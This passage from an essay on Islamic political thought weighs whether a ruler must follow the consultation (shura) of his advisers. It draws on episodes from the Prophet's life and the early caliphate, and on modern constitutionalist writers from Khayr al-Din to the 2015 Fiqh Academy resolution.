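Al-Raysuni replies that the Prophet stated an opinion but did not insist on it, and that the decision to march did not cause the defeat. The Prophet had posted archers on the mountainside with orders to stay there however the battle went. When the archers saw the Muslims winning, they came down to collect spoils, and the battle turned against the Muslims. Al-Raysuni adds that neither the Prophet nor the Companions who fought there ever blamed the choice of battlefield.

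The evidence is mostly on his side. Al-Bukhari's chapter on the battle, in Hadith Unlocked's *Maghazi (Military Expeditions) Led by the Prophet*, quotes Qur'an 3:152, which describes the Muslims cutting down their enemies until they themselves lost heart, quarrelled and disobeyed. Dawood Raz's commentary on *Hadith 4043* also blames the archers. The timing of 3:159 is a further problem for Huwaydi. Its command to "consult them" came straight after this battle, so it seems unlikely to have been a warning to the Prophet against following his Companions' advice.

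Al-Raysuni is a little too quick, though, to say that a similar breach could have happened anywhere. The archers mattered so much because the army was fighting in the open, and a defence from inside Medina might not have depended on them. It's also unclear why one defeat should settle whether majorities bind. A good procedure sometimes produces a bad result, and a victory at Uhud would not have settled the question either.

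Apart from the defeat, there is the harder question of whether the Prophet had to follow the advice or only chose to. The Companions' apology suggests that they thought he had a choice. They said they had no right to force him, and in the story he doesn't correct them. A defender of binding consultation could reply that they were reluctant to pressure a prophet, and that nobody need feel the same reluctance about an ordinary ruler. This is a reasonable reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer use Uhud alone to prove that consultation is binding.

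The Prophet's refusal to turn back is awkward for the binding view too. Al-Raysuni says that only some of the Companions changed their minds. Al-Bukhari, in *The Book of Holding Fast to the Book and the Sunna*, writes that "they" advised him to go out and "they" then advised him to stay. If he meant the same people, the Prophet followed a majority and then overrode one a short time later. Al-Bukhari's reading of 3:159, that consultation comes before resolve, would explain this, and an army about to march can't keep debating its plan. But in this story the Prophet decided when the debate was over, and a ruler with that power can limit what his advisers' votes achieve.

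### The treaty with Ghatafan

In 627 a coalition besieged Medina, which the Muslims defended with a trench. As the siege wore on, the Prophet looked for a way to split his enemies. He negotiated with Ghatafan, the tribe least committed to the coalition, and they agreed to withdraw in return for a third of that year's date harvest. He made the deal conditional on the approval of his Companions, especially the leading Supporters. When he consulted them, the agreement had already been drafted in writing.

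Al-Raysuni names four chiefs whom the Prophet asked, all called Sa'd. When they learned that the plan was only his attempt to relieve their suffering, and neither a revelation nor his own desire, Sa'd ibn Mu'adh spoke for them. He said that even as idol-worshippers they had never given Ghatafan dates except by sale or as hospitality, and they would not start now. The Prophet told them it would be as they had said, and Sa'd struck out the text.

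Al-Raysuni reads this as the Prophet abandoning his own plan for that of advisers who represented most of Medina's Muslims. Their view was more than ordinary advice, because he had made their approval a condition. But the dates belonged to the Supporters, and a negotiator who offers other people's crops needs their consent for that reason alone. It doesn't follow that he needs a majority for decisions about things nobody in particular owns.

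The Prophet did something similar after the battle of Hunayn, when he wanted to return captives to the defeated Hawazin tribe. He asked the fighters who held them to agree, and told those unwilling to give theirs up freely that he would compensate them from later spoils. The crowd shouted its approval, but he replied that he could not tell who had consented and sent everyone away to talk to their leaders, who then reported back. He took great care over consent, but again he was asking people to give up something they held.

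The chiefs asked whether the treaty was a revelation, the Prophet's own wish, or a plan made for their benefit. This suggests that they might have accepted it if he had wanted it for himself. If so, they did not think that their refusal bound him in every case.

### Hudaybiyya

The Prophet most clearly overrode his Companions in 628. He had set out for Mecca on pilgrimage but instead made a truce with Quraysh at Hudaybiyya, on terms that his Companions thought humiliating. Umar asked him why Muslims should make concessions when they were in the right. After the agreement, a Muslim named Abu Jandal arrived in chains, and the Prophet handed him back as the terms required. Years later, during the civil war battle of Siffin, Sahl ibn Hunayf urged people to distrust their own opinions, recalling that he would have defied the Prophet's order that day at Hudaybiyya if he could. Al-Bukhari includes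 this report in *The Book of Holding Fast*.

Defenders of a ruler's discretion can point out that the Prophet made the treaty over nearly everyone's objections and that Muslims came to honour the decision. Al-Raysuni replies that he was obeying God. On the way to Mecca the Prophet's camel had knelt and refused to go on, and he said that God was holding her back. He answered Umar that he was God's Messenger and would never disobey Him. On this account he was not weighing advice, and later rulers can't copy him. Al-Raysuni also rejects the suggestion that the treaty was a military ruse the Prophet had to keep secret, arguing that prophets don't make covenants as tricks.

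This explanation is plausible, although neither the camel nor the answer to Umar shows that God had dictated the particular terms. Some commentators report that the Prophet consulted on one matter connected with Hudaybiyya and acted on Abu Bakr's opinion, whereas al-Raysuni says he sought no counsel on any aspect of the treaty. Even if al-Raysuni is wrong about that, the case is poor support for an ordinary ruler's freedom to override the people he consults, because the Companions accepted a decision they hated in the belief that the Prophet received messages from God.

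### Abu Bakr's refusals

Abu Bakr, the first caliph, could not claim revelation, so his decisions are in some ways better evidence about later rulers than the Prophet's are. When the Prophet died, some tribes refused to pay zakat, the alms tax, and Abu Bakr decided to fight them. Umar objected that the Prophet had ordered war only until people declared that there is no god but God, after which their lives and property were safe "except for a right they owe". Abu Bakr swore to fight anyone who separated prayer from alms, which the Prophet had joined. Umar then came to agree with him.

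Those who think advice doesn't bind a ruler treat Abu Bakr's war over alms as a case of a caliph standing alone and being proved right. On al-Bukhari's account, however, the war was outside the scope of shura. He wrote that Abu Bakr paid no attention to consultation because he already had the Prophet's ruling on people who separate prayer from alms. Later leaders, al-Bukhari added, consulted trustworthy scholars on permissible matters to find the easiest course.

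But Umar was also quoting the Prophet. He and Abu Bakr disagreed about what an accepted saying required, and Abu Bakr, as caliph, acted on his own reading. If a ruler may decide for himself that a text has settled the matter, he can avoid much unwelcome advice, even under a strict rule that consultation is binding. The case is less stark because Abu Bakr eventually persuaded Umar, his chief critic.

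The dispatch of Usama's army raises the same issue. Before his death, the Prophet ordered an expedition towards Syria under Usama ibn Zayd, who was about twenty. In the traditional account, leading Companions urged Abu Bakr to keep the army at home because tribes around Medina were in revolt, and some of the Supporters asked for an older commander. Abu Bakr refused both requests because the Prophet had ordered the expedition and appointed Usama himself.

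Defenders of discretion count this as an override, while their opponents say Abu Bakr was carrying out the Prophet's standing order. Both descriptions fit. But an order to march depends more on circumstances than a rule about alms does, and the revolt had changed the situation since the Prophet gave the order. Abu Bakr decided for himself whether it still applied, a question on which a commander might want advice.

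Al-Raysuni also quotes an instruction from Abu Bakr that supports the other side, which holds that consultation is binding. Abu Bakr wrote to Amr ibn al-As, one of his commanders, "Consult with them, and do not oppose what they tell you." But this instruction bound a subordinate, and it doesn't show that Abu Bakr thought he was under the same obligation.

### The conquered land of Iraq

Under Umar, the second caliph, Muslim armies conquered Iraq, and the fighters wanted its farmland divided among them like other booty. Umar proposed to leave the inhabitants on the land, tax it, and use the income for the whole community. He consulted the senior Emigrants. Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf sided with the fighters, while Uthman, Ali, Talha and Umar's son agreed with Umar. Umar then called in ten leading Supporters, five from each of their two tribes.

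According to the jurist Abu Yusuf, whose account al-Raysuni reproduces, Umar told the ten that he was only one of them and did not want them to follow his whim. He argued that the frontiers needed men and that cities such as Damascus, Kufa and Basra needed garrisons. If the land went to the present fighters, he said, nothing would be left to pay for these troops or to support later generations. All ten agreed with him.

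One possible objection is that Umar had already made up his mind and was collecting support. Al-Raysuni replies that a man determined to act alone would not have opened the question. This argument is weak, since leaders often consult to make a decision they have already reached easier to accept. He also stresses that most of the knowledgeable Companions backed Umar, which is a fair point if the report is accurate.

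A bigger problem with the evidence is that the reports disagree about who persuaded whom. In one version Umar convinces his advisers, but Abu Ubayd, another early writer, preserved reports in which Umar wanted to divide the land and a single adviser talked him out of it. In one of these, Ali advises him to leave it as a source of income for the Muslims. In another, set in Syria, Mu'adh ibn Jabal warns him that the revenue would pass by inheritance to a few people and leave later Muslims with nothing. None of the reports describes him giving up a view he still holds because most of his advisers oppose it.

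The fighters claimed that the land in Iraq was theirs, but they lost. Ownership there was disputed, and Umar asked people other than the claimants to help him settle it. The Supporters at the Trench had been able to veto the treaty because nobody doubted that the dates belonged to them.

### How the first caliphs took office

Abu Bakr came to power in a hurry. While Ali and al-Zubayr stayed away, the Supporters met to choose one of their own as leader. Abu Bakr and Umar went to the meeting. After a noisy argument, Umar took Abu Bakr's hand and pledged allegiance to him, and others followed. Umar later admitted that the pledge had been sudden and said that God had averted its harm. He warned that anyone who pledged allegiance without consulting the Muslims risked getting both himself and his candidate killed.

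Abu Bakr then named Umar as his successor. He asked several leading men about Umar, and when some of the Companions complained of Umar's severity, he told them that he had appointed the best of them. According to one report, he also asked the people whether they approved of his choice, and they did. Al-Raysuni treats this as honest consultation. Ghazi al-Shammari is much more sceptical in an Arabic article whose title means "Shura between theory and practice" (2000). He argues that before Umar, nobody had treated shura as the way to choose a caliph. He points out that Umar said he would have appointed one of several men if they had still been alive, and that Umar turned to a council only because he had nobody to name.

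In 644 Umar, fatally wounded by an attacker, left the choice of the next caliph to six men: Uthman, Ali, Talha, al-Zubayr, Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas and Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf. Crone summarises the earliest accounts of what followed. The six had three days to choose one of themselves. In most versions Talha was away. The others debated for two days without result, since each wanted the office. Abd al-Rahman then offered to give up his claim if the rest would let him choose, and they accepted. He asked the candidates whom they would support if they were not running, and sounded out leading men in Medina. On the last morning he asked Ali and Uthman in the mosque whether they would follow the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and the practice of the first two caliphs. Ali promised to do so as far as he could. Uthman simply said yes, and Abd al-Rahman pledged allegiance to him.

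Some accounts add that Umar ordered the killing of any minority that held out. Al-Shammari takes these orders at face value and says such an arrangement cannot count as shura among the Muslims. Crone finds the orders rather implausible, but thinks they show what the storytellers believed the council was for. Umar had picked the men over whom the community was likely to split, and the alternative to agreement was civil war. She concludes that the council was a way to make rivals for power agree among themselves. A contender could withdraw without losing face, and the winner would owe him a favour.

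Al-Raysuni compares Abd al-Rahman's consultation to a popular referendum. He relies on Ibn Kathir, who wrote about seven hundred years later that Abd al-Rahman worked for three days and nights and consulted even secluded women and boys in Qur'an schools. In the much earlier accounts that Crone summarises, Abd al-Rahman did most of the consulting in a single night. Crone also cautions against calling the procedure democratic, since nobody had voted on the six and there was no ballot. In a small town where people could see who had support, the aim was consensus, and openly counting the minority would have made it harder for the losers to accept the outcome.

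Crone warns that the earliest accounts of the council date from about a century after it, that all are partisan, and that their compilers knew about the civil wars that followed. She says nobody will ever know what happened. She still thinks the council was real, because the partisans quarrelled over the people in it but took the institution for granted, and because invented formal institutions are unusual in early Islamic sources.

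The council kept the peace only until 656, when rebels killed Uthman. For the next century, rival leaders called for a shura to choose the caliph. Mu'awiya demanded one and then took power without it. Ibn al-Zubayr did the same, and his follower Abu Hurra asked him why he had not waited and consulted. Around 800, the theologian al-Asamm approved of Umar's council but thought the method no longer workable because the community had grown too large to meet and agree. Like Umar's council, the calls for a shura concerned how a ruler took office, not whether he had to obey his advisers afterwards.

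### A habit of consulting

The cases are better evidence of a habit of consultation than of a rule. It would be hard to explain so many stories of consultation, from such different tellers, unless the Prophet and the first caliphs regularly asked for advice, even if half the details are wrong. The stories also show that these leaders were willing to change their plans. But none of them contains a statement that the majority's view binds the leader, and al-Raysuni concedes that the accounts of the Prophet's life include no such explicit instruction. He also writes that the early Muslims paid little attention to how many people supported each view, as long as the general trend was clear, and that one person with a good argument could win over the rest. It is hard to derive a rule about counting votes from that practice.

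Defenders of the ruler's discretion would need a caliph who overrode most of his advisers on a question that no text governed, and these episodes don't clearly provide one either. Abu Bakr appealed to the Prophet's rulings and orders, and Umar had most of his advisers with him on the land of Iraq, at least in the version where he favoured keeping it undivided from the start.

The Prophet's access to revelation limits what either side can conclude from his conduct. When people slandered his wife A'isha, he consulted Ali and Usama ibn Zayd about divorcing her, and they gave conflicting advice. Then a revelation cleared her, and he punished the slanderers without regard to the disagreement. No later ruler can expect revelation to correct a mistaken decision. This supports al-Raysuni's view that other leaders need advice more than the Prophet did. It is a weaker reason for requiring them to follow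 that advice, because their advisers have no revelation to correct them either.

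## How did shura become an argument for parliaments?

Most earlier jurists left a ruler free to decide against his advisers. In the 1860s, officials and journalists in Tunis and Istanbul began citing shura to argue for councils that a ruler could not ignore. By 1909, senior clerics in Egypt, Turkey and the Shia seminary cities of Iraq had also endorsed constitutional government. European power was the main pressure on all of them. France had taken Algeria, foreign governments kept intervening in Ottoman affairs, and these writers thought that arbitrary rule had left Muslim states too weak to resist.

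### Restraining the ruler

Khayr al-Din al-Tunisi (d. 1890) wrote as an administrator, having headed the parliament that Tunisia established in 1860. He later served as chief minister, first of Tunisia and then of the Ottoman Empire. Kurzman (2002) reprints a long extract from his book *The Surest Path* (1867) in *Modernist Islam, 1840-1940*, an anthology of translated texts. Khayr al-Din wanted Muslims to adopt European administrative reforms. To readers who distrusted foreign institutions, he replied that the Prophet had dug the trench around Medina on the advice of a Persian.

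Khayr al-Din derived the duty to consult much as earlier jurists had: God commanded even the Prophet to consult, though he could have done without advice. He then added a theory of power. People need a ruler to restrain them from harming one another, but a ruler with unlimited power will oppress them, so someone must restrain the ruler too. A law isn't enough, because someone has to enforce it when it is broken. Among Muslims, scholars and notables had the job of resisting a ruler's wrongdoing, while Europeans had given it to councils and a free press. He thought both had the same aim, "to demand an accounting from the state". Because this argument compares functions, it doesn't depend on early Muslims having had anything like a parliament, and historical objections weaken it less than they weaken some later versions.

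Khayr al-Din argues that every kind of king should consult. A king who knows what is good for the country and wants it will find other opinions helpful, one who knows but follows his appetites needs opposition, and one who is ignorant and weak needs assistance. He says England reached its peak under George III, who was mad. That account is generous, since Britain lost its American colonies during George's reign. A good chief minister can't replace the council, because the king can dismiss him and jealous courtiers will sabotage his orders. Khayr al-Din once asked a European notable why his countrymen limited a king they admired so much. The man answered by asking who could guarantee that the king and his descendants would stay upright.

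Some Muslims objected that giving a council a share in policy would reduce the caliph's authority. In reply, Khayr al-Din cited al-Mawardi, who had allowed a caliph to delegate the running of affairs to a vizier acting on his own judgment. Khayr al-Din reasoned that if a caliph may share power with one man, he may certainly share it with a group, whose combined opinion is more likely to be correct. But this shows only that a caliph may share power. Al-Mawardi's caliph chose his vizier and could presumably have governed without one, so the obligation to share power has to come from the argument about oppression. Khayr al-Din also cited Umar's instruction that four of his six electors should prevail over two, though that concerned the choice of a caliph, not policy.

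In a parable by Khayr al-Din, a garden owner wants to prune his trees, but his helpers know that pruning at that time of year would kill them. Khayr al-Din says that stopping the owner would not restrict his authority over the garden, and that an owner who refused such advice would deserve to lose the garden. A ruler has even less right to act as he likes, because he is more like an orphan's guardian than an owner and may act only in the public interest. Khayr al-Din still leaves the caliph to issue and carry out every decision, but those who loose and bind do more than advise him. They can block him, and ministers answer to them. The parable is easiest to accept when the helpers clearly know more than the owner, and it is less useful as a guide when they disagree among themselves.

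### From advice to legislation

The Ottoman poet and journalist Namik Kemal (d. 1888) went further the following year, in an article for an exile newspaper in London that Kurzman also includes. He argues that people are created free but need protection from each other, which only their combined strength can provide. Since that strength comes from all of them, sovereignty belongs to all of them. As proof, he cites Islamic law, under which a judge appointed by the people of a town cannot give valid judgments, because appointing judges is the government's right. But if the people pledge allegiance to a new caliph, he becomes caliph and the old one loses all authority, because the community has the right to grant that office.

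The public can't govern directly, so it delegates the work. Kemal says that this delegation has limits. A community may not make anyone an absolute ruler or hand all lawmaking to a single person, since nobody has the right to wrong himself and no generation may harm the ones after it. He wants the state to publish its fundamental principles and adopt "the method of consultation", by which he means an assembly that takes legislative power away from the government. He compares making laws to a state's will and executing them to its actions, and argues that nothing checks people who control both.

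Kemal's article takes its title from Qur'an 3:159, "And seek their counsel in the matter". The title omits the next clause, about resolving, which defenders of a ruler's discretion rely on. Kemal's argument depends much more on natural rights and the pledge of allegiance than on the verse, which by itself would not transfer lawmaking from a ruler to those he consults. He also quotes scripture a little loosely elsewhere. To show that no sultan owns the state, he cites a verse saying that kingship belongs to God alone, but his translator notes that he seems to have deliberately dropped the word showing that it refers to the Day of Judgment.

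Kemal had practical reasons too. He asked whether the government could have raised its internal debt from 22 million liras to 40 million if an assembly had been watching. When officials gave out free cotton seed during the American Civil War, some farmers refused it because they suspected a hidden motive. Kemal thought people would trust the government only if they supervised it.

Opponents said that the empire's peoples spoke too many languages and were too ignorant for an assembly. Kemal replied convincingly that the provincial councils already debated in Turkish, and that Montenegro, Serbia and Egypt had councils of their own. He was less convincing on what would happen if Greek deputies opposed sending troops to Crete, where Greeks were in revolt. He said that once the assembly had its rules, nobody would dare to defend the rebels, but an assembly isn't really being consulted about Crete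 if its deputies don't dare to object.

Ali Suavi (d. 1878), another Ottoman exile, wrote in 1870 about how an assembly could represent a whole people. He believed that the first Muslims had lived in a democracy. When Umar wore a robe too large to have been made from his share of some Yemeni cloth, a man in the congregation refused to obey him until Umar's son explained that he had given his own share to his father. In those days the people could gather in the mosque and decide, but a large population has to elect deputies. Since deputies almost never agree unanimously, they have to go by the majority. Suavi questioned whether it meant anything to call the opinion of most of the deputies present the opinion of the people, but he accepted it as the best practicable option. For the Ottoman Empire he recommended keeping the sultan, adding an elected chamber, and removing ministers who lost its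 support.

Kemal later helped to draft the Ottoman constitution of 1876. The sultan turned against constitutionalism the next year and had its supporters arrested.

### Abduh and Rida

In 1903 the American scholar Duncan Black Macdonald wrote that Islam ruled out constitutional government because a caliph could not set up an assembly with rights against himself. A year later Muhammad Abduh (d. 1905), Egypt's highest religious official, wrote privately that he supported a parliamentary democracy. Kurzman reports Abduh's position but not his reasoning, so this is mainly evidence that support for parliamentary democracy had reached the top of the Sunni religious establishment. In 1908 the chief religious authority of the Ottoman Empire also declared his support for constitutionalism.

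Rashid Rida (d. 1935), Abduh's student and collaborator, gave a fuller account in the early 1920s in his treatise *al-Khilafa* ("The Caliphate"). He writes that the Qur'an, the Sunna, the general practice of the first four caliphs, and consultation all limit a Muslim ruler, whom many people wrongly imagine to be absolute.

Rida holds that the ruler must consult on everything that neither a text nor a sound consensus has settled. The ruler must also consult where a text exists but is not decisive and leaves room for ijtihad, above all in politics and war, where decisions depend on the public interest. Even where a text on such matters is clear, the ruler must consult about how to carry it out, because the right method varies with time and place.

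The middle category matters most. Under Rida's rule, a caliph in Abu Bakr's position before the war over alms would have had to consult unless the Prophet's ruling really was decisive. Rida's reason is that the community's interests are too varied to list and keep changing, so no fixed set of rules could cover them.

Rida also disagrees with the early scholars who thought that the Prophet needed no advice. He cites sound reports in which the Prophet tells people that they know their worldly affairs better than he does. Rida concludes that, outside revelation, the Prophet was a human being who relied on others for knowledge that people acquire by experience. Consultation therefore does more than teach good manners, and even a confident ruler can hardly claim to need it less than the Prophet did. Rida names consultation as a limit, but he means that the ruler must consult. The passage has no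 rule for cases where the ruler and his advisers still disagree.

### The steps of the argument

None of these men sets out the whole case for a parliament in one place, but a reader can assemble it from their work:

1. Public affairs belong to the community, which is why its pledge makes a caliph.
2. The whole community can't meet to discuss them.
3. Those who loose and bind therefore act on its behalf.
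4. Election is a sound way to find out who those people are.

Election is the newest part of the argument, since in practice those who loose and bind had been men of recognised standing whom nobody had voted for. Classical law fixed no procedure for selecting them, so modern writers can fairly say that election fills a gap in the law without contradicting it. Some also look for a precedent. In *Shura (Consultation) and Democracy* (2012), the Mauritanian jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah points to the headmen who spoke for the Prophet's fighters after Hunayn, which he finds very similar to representative elections. The likeness is real but limited, because the headmen reported what each man had agreed to give up, whereas a deputy decides on other people's behalf.

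The argument also doesn't show that consultation must be binding, because a community could elect its advisers and still leave the final decision to the ruler. A writer who wants parliament to make the final decision needs a further argument, such as Khayr al-Din's claim that a ruler needs a restrainer, Kemal's separation of lawmaking from government, or a general case for majority rule.

### An assembly in the absence of the Imam

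Iran's constitutional revolution of 1906 forced Shia scholars to take sides. They could not simply adopt the Sunni argument, because in Shia doctrine rightful authority belongs to an infallible Imam, the last of whom went into hiding in 874. Muhammad Husayn Na'ini (d. 1936) offered the best-known solution in *Government in the Islamic Perspective* (1909). He was assistant to a leading scholar of Najaf and had helped arrange a religious ruling in favour of the constitutionalists.

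Na'ini divides governments into two kinds. In a possessive government, the ruler treats the nation as his property. In a preservative one, he is a steward with limited duties, and citizens can question him safely. He argues that an infallible Imam would be the best guarantee of stewardship. Without one, a nation might still get a just king, but this is extremely rare. The nation therefore needs two substitutes, a constitution that limits the government's power and an assembly of wise and expert people who supervise it. The revolution had given Iran such an assembly, whose Persian name, translated as the Assembly of National Consultation, included the word shura. The shah dissolved it by force in 1908, the year before the treatise.

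Under this scheme the ministers answer to the assembly, and the assembly answers to every individual in the nation. Absolute rule returns if nobody supervises the ministers, and the deputies become an oligarchy themselves if they escape supervision. Suavi and Kemal gave less thought to the danger of an oligarchy of deputies.

According to Na'ini, the assembly's legitimacy rests on the nation's choice for Sunnis, but for Shia it rests on the jurists, who represent the Hidden Imam. The assembly must therefore include jurists or people acting with their permission, though he adds that it is enough if senior jurists correct and confirm its decisions. An elected majority would therefore bind the shah, but the jurists could overrule it.

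In the introduction to the treatise, he argues more from the wickedness of tyranny than from the verses about consultation. He reasons that only God has unquestionable authority, so obeying a despot amounts to idolatry. Like Suavi, he tells the story of Umar's robe, although Shia tradition is generally hostile to Umar. He also recalls that the Prophet's daughter sent a necklace as ransom for her husband, and that the Prophet wanted to return it but first asked the Muslims to give up their shares in it. According to WikiShia's online encyclopedia article *Tanbih al-umma wa-tanzih al-milla*, the treatise as a whole also deals with shura, legislation and majority voting from the standpoint of Shia law.

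Na'ini later gave up politics and supported the rise of the Pahlavi dictatorship in the 1920s. According to one story, possibly invented, he urged people to throw every copy of the book into the Tigris.

### Does a legislature usurp God's law?

Shaykh Fazlallah Nuri, a senior cleric in Tehran, at first supported the revolution but later turned against it. Salsabili (2019), in *Religiosity and Violence Reconsidered*, presents him and Muhammad Kazim Khurasani, who backed the constitution, as the two major religious leaders of the time. According to *Nuri, Fazlallah (1843–1909)*, an encyclopedia entry, Nuri agreed that Iran needed the rule of law and restrictions on the king. He wanted a constitution based on the sharia and thought the one on offer was incompatible with Islam.

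Nuri objected to the assembly's power to make law. According to Masoumi's *An Explanation of Sheikh Fazlollah Nouri's Jurisprudential Foundations*, he started from the absolute sovereignty of divine law and regarded anything parliament enacted independently of it as an innovation. This is a serious charge in Islamic law because it means adding to religion something God did not put there. Other clerics argued that the sharia was already complete and needed no new laws, and that legislation belonged to God alone.

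The usual reply is that consultation doesn't apply to matters a clear text has settled. It covers matters like taxes, roads and the conduct of war, where even a complete sacred law leaves people with choices. This rebuts the claim that every legislature usurps God's place, but it doesn't resolve who would stop a majority that overrode a clear text. Nuri, whom the constitutionalists hanged in 1909, had raised that worry, and Na'ini effectively conceded the point when he gave senior jurists the power to correct the assembly. Their written positions were closer than their quarrel suggests.

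Na'ini accused his clerical opponents of protecting despotism in the name of religion. They had claimed, among other things, that equality would abolish every legal difference between Muslims and non-Muslims, or between children and adults. He answered that equality meant subjecting officials and citizens to the same law. He also wrote that religious tyranny is much harder to uproot than political tyranny, because it controls people's hearts. That belief is hard to reconcile with his support for giving jurists a veto. He may have trusted the scholars of Najaf, but he argued for institutions on the grounds that good men are too rare to rely on.

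### An old word for a modern institution

By the late twentieth century, Islamists commonly equated shura with parliament. Gudrun Krämer (1993), in a survey for MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East, examined mainstream Sunni Arab writers, including members of the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt and Jordan and of the Tunisian movement Ennahda. Most of them regarded shura as required and binding. They accepted majority decisions and wanted an elected council. They described the ruler as the community's agent, whom the community could supervise and, if necessary, depose. Krämer notes that these writers spoke for educated urban men, not for Muslims in general.

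Krämer observes that shura originally meant only consultation, in private as well as public matters, but that these writers presented it as equivalent to parliamentary rule. Her account of the original meaning is slightly too narrow, given Patricia Crone's evidence that early sources also used the word for choosing a ruler. But choosing a caliph from among a few rivals isn't parliamentary government, so her criticism still holds.

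The council these writers had in mind also differed from most parliaments. Krämer describes it as a body of experts who judge what is objectively right for the common good, rather than one where parties bargain over conflicting interests. In this the writers were closer to al-Qurtubi, who told the person consulting to look for the soundest opinion, than to the parliaments they were claiming as Islamic. Many of them would allow political parties only within "the framework of Islam", without settling who defines the framework. Voters can choose experts, but if the council's task is to discover the right answer, it is hard to see why the losing side should go on opposing the decision after the vote.

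Some of the early constitutionalists also claimed that Europe had taken its political principles from Islam. Na'ini says that Europeans learned them from Muslim books after the Crusades. The Ottoman writer Şemseddin Sami Frashëri had complained about such claims, mainly those about science, in an 1880s article that Kurzman reprints. He granted that Europe had once borrowed a good deal from Muslims, but thought that exaggerating how much had created a new fanaticism, in which people dismissed European civilisation as stolen and saw no need to learn from it.

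Soage (2014), in *Shūrà and Democracy*, asks whether Islamist authors were simply promoting Western democracy by "painting it with the brush of Islam". This is partly true of Khayr al-Din, who said openly that he described Europe so that Muslims could choose what suited them. That doesn't mean his religious argument was insincere. He had real precedents for resisting a bad ruler, and he thought a council could do so better than brave individuals. The historical objection is much stronger against anyone who claims that the Qur'an or the first caliphs had laid down parliamentary government.

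Soage also considers thinkers who accept shura but reject democracy. Their position is coherent, because one can hold that a ruler must consult while denying that the people may legislate as they please. According to Krämer, those who insist on God's sole sovereignty argue that all people are equal, so nobody may impose his will on others, and that people are too weak to master their desires, so only divine law can free them from one another. She replies that divine law doesn't apply itself, and that the people who interpret it have the same weaknesses as everyone else. Her reply is strong and seems to support more consultation, but it doesn't show that an electorate would interpret the law any better.

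Others accept the procedures of democracy without its theory. In *Shura and Democracy In The Contemporary Arab-Islamic Political Thought*, a doctoral dissertation from Jordan, Abuanzah (2014) concludes that the two systems differ over the sovereignty of the nation and over political pluralism, but he sees nothing to prevent shura from using democratic mechanisms.

### Resolution 205

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Shūrā (Consultation) and Democracy* (2015) adopts much the same compromise. The Academy is the body of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim-majority states. It passed the text as Resolution 205 at a meeting in Kuwait that March. The resolution cites both 42:38 and 3:159 and declares shura a basic rule of Islamic life and government that Muslims must observe.

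The Academy ruled that there is in principle "no harm" in using democratic mechanisms for private or public interests. Users must detach them from the philosophy of popular rule, keep to the sharia and respect the particular character of each Muslim country. The ruling permits elections but doesn't require a state to hold them. The condition about philosophy is hard to apply, because a ballot works the same way whether voters think their authority comes from God or from themselves. The difference would appear only when a majority wanted something the sharia forbids.

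In Resolution 205, the Academy asked researchers to develop new forms of shura but did not specify whether a ruler must follow the advice he receives or who should give it. A king who listens to an appointed council and then does as he likes could cite the resolution in his defence. So could a government whose elected parliament makes its laws, provided they comply with the sharia.

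## What are the best modern arguments that consultation binds, and that it does not?

Modern writers on both sides admit that no text settles whether consultation binds the ruler. Al-Raysuni, who argues that it does, concedes that the Qur'an has no explicit ruling on whether a leader must adopt the majority's view. Muhammad Shafi, the Pakistani mufti, holds that nobody can prove from the Qur'an, the Prophet's sayings or the Companions' practice that a majority binds the ruler. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which side needs proof. Shafi treats the ruler as free unless a text binds him, while Al-Raysuni thinks a shared affair belongs to the whole group unless a text gives it to one man.

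Sundus Shaykh Ali surveys both sides in her 2015 master's thesis from Nablus, *al-Shura wa'l-aliyyat al-mu'asira li-tanfidhiha* ("Shura and the contemporary mechanisms for carrying it out"). She names Abd al-Qadir Awda, Muhammad al-Ghazali and Yusuf al-Qaradawi as modern supporters of binding consultation, and the Egyptian preacher Muhammad Mutawalli al-Sha'rawi and the Syrian scholar Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti as opponents. Her list of earlier supporters is less reliable, because it includes al-Jassas and Ibn Taymiyyah, who both told leaders to look for the best-supported opinion, whoever held it. She also writes that scholars don't really disagree, since all of them would allow the removal of a ruler who never consults. But Ibn Arafah would not have allowed it, and the rule wouldn't remove a ruler who consults his advisers but always overrides them.

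She reports an opposing argument from Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, an Iraqi Shia jurist, who reasoned that if the Prophet had meant to leave the community under a system of shura, he would have taught people its limits and details. Shaykh Ali replies that the law left the form open so that each age could design its own. Al-Sadr was writing about who should lead after the Prophet, so his point bears more on choosing a ruler than on obeying advisers. It is still awkward for the binding view, because leaving the form open explains why there are no rules about committees and ballots, but not why there is no simple instruction to follow the majority.

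### Reports about following advice

Al-Raysuni looks for something close to that sentence in reports about the Prophet. In one, which Shafi also quotes, the Prophet says that Muslims should consult on cases that no text covers and not rely on one person's opinion. Al-Raysuni notes that the Prophet did not add "then let your leader decide on it". It is natural to read "one person" as including the leader, though it could also mean a single adviser.

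In another report, the Prophet tells Abu Bakr and Umar that if the two of them agreed, he would not go against their advice. Al-Raysuni reasons that if the Prophet would yield to two of his own followers, an ordinary ruler has far more reason to yield to a council of his equals. Shafi cites the same saying for the opposite view, because Abu Bakr and Umar were only two men among many and, he says, the Prophet often preferred their opinion to that of most other Companions. Shafi seems to be right on the narrow question of majorities, but the saying is also a poor defence of a ruler's discretion, because in it the Prophet gives up the final decision when the two men agree.

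In a third report, a man asks the Prophet what prudence is, and the Prophet answers that it is to take counsel with someone and then act on the advice. Al-Raysuni found this in *al-Marasil*, Abu Dawud's collection of reports whose chains of transmission skip the Companion who should have heard the Prophet speak. He concludes cautiously that acting on advice is required "or at the very least, fitting". The weaker conclusion is safer, because someone can be imprudent without breaking a law, as when a patient ignores a good doctor.

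Shaykh Ali cites Muhammad Asad, an Austrian-born convert who became a Pakistani diplomat, for the rule that a head of state must accept his council's decisions. Asad relied on a report that would give the binding view stronger support. In it, someone asks the Prophet about the "resolve" in Qur'an 3:159, and he says it means consulting people of sound judgement and then following them. If the report is authentic, the word that defenders of discretion most depend on means nearly the opposite of what they think. Oddly, al-Raysuni leaves the report out of his evidence on majorities. The Arabic words for resolve (*'azm*) and prudence (*hazm*) differ by one letter, so the two reports may be versions of a single saying.

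Asad was also franker than al-Raysuni about the first four caliphs. He accepted that they sometimes followed the majority of their advisers, sometimes the minority and sometimes neither. He thought they had good reasons, because the state was growing too fast for advisers to keep up with events across it, and tribal loyalties might bias their advice. Those conditions had passed, in his view, and he wondered whether Muslim history would have gone differently if Uthman had held himself bound by a proper council. But modern rulers can make the same excuses, since they also have information their advisers lack and suspect those advisers of serving a faction.

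### The Queen of Sheba

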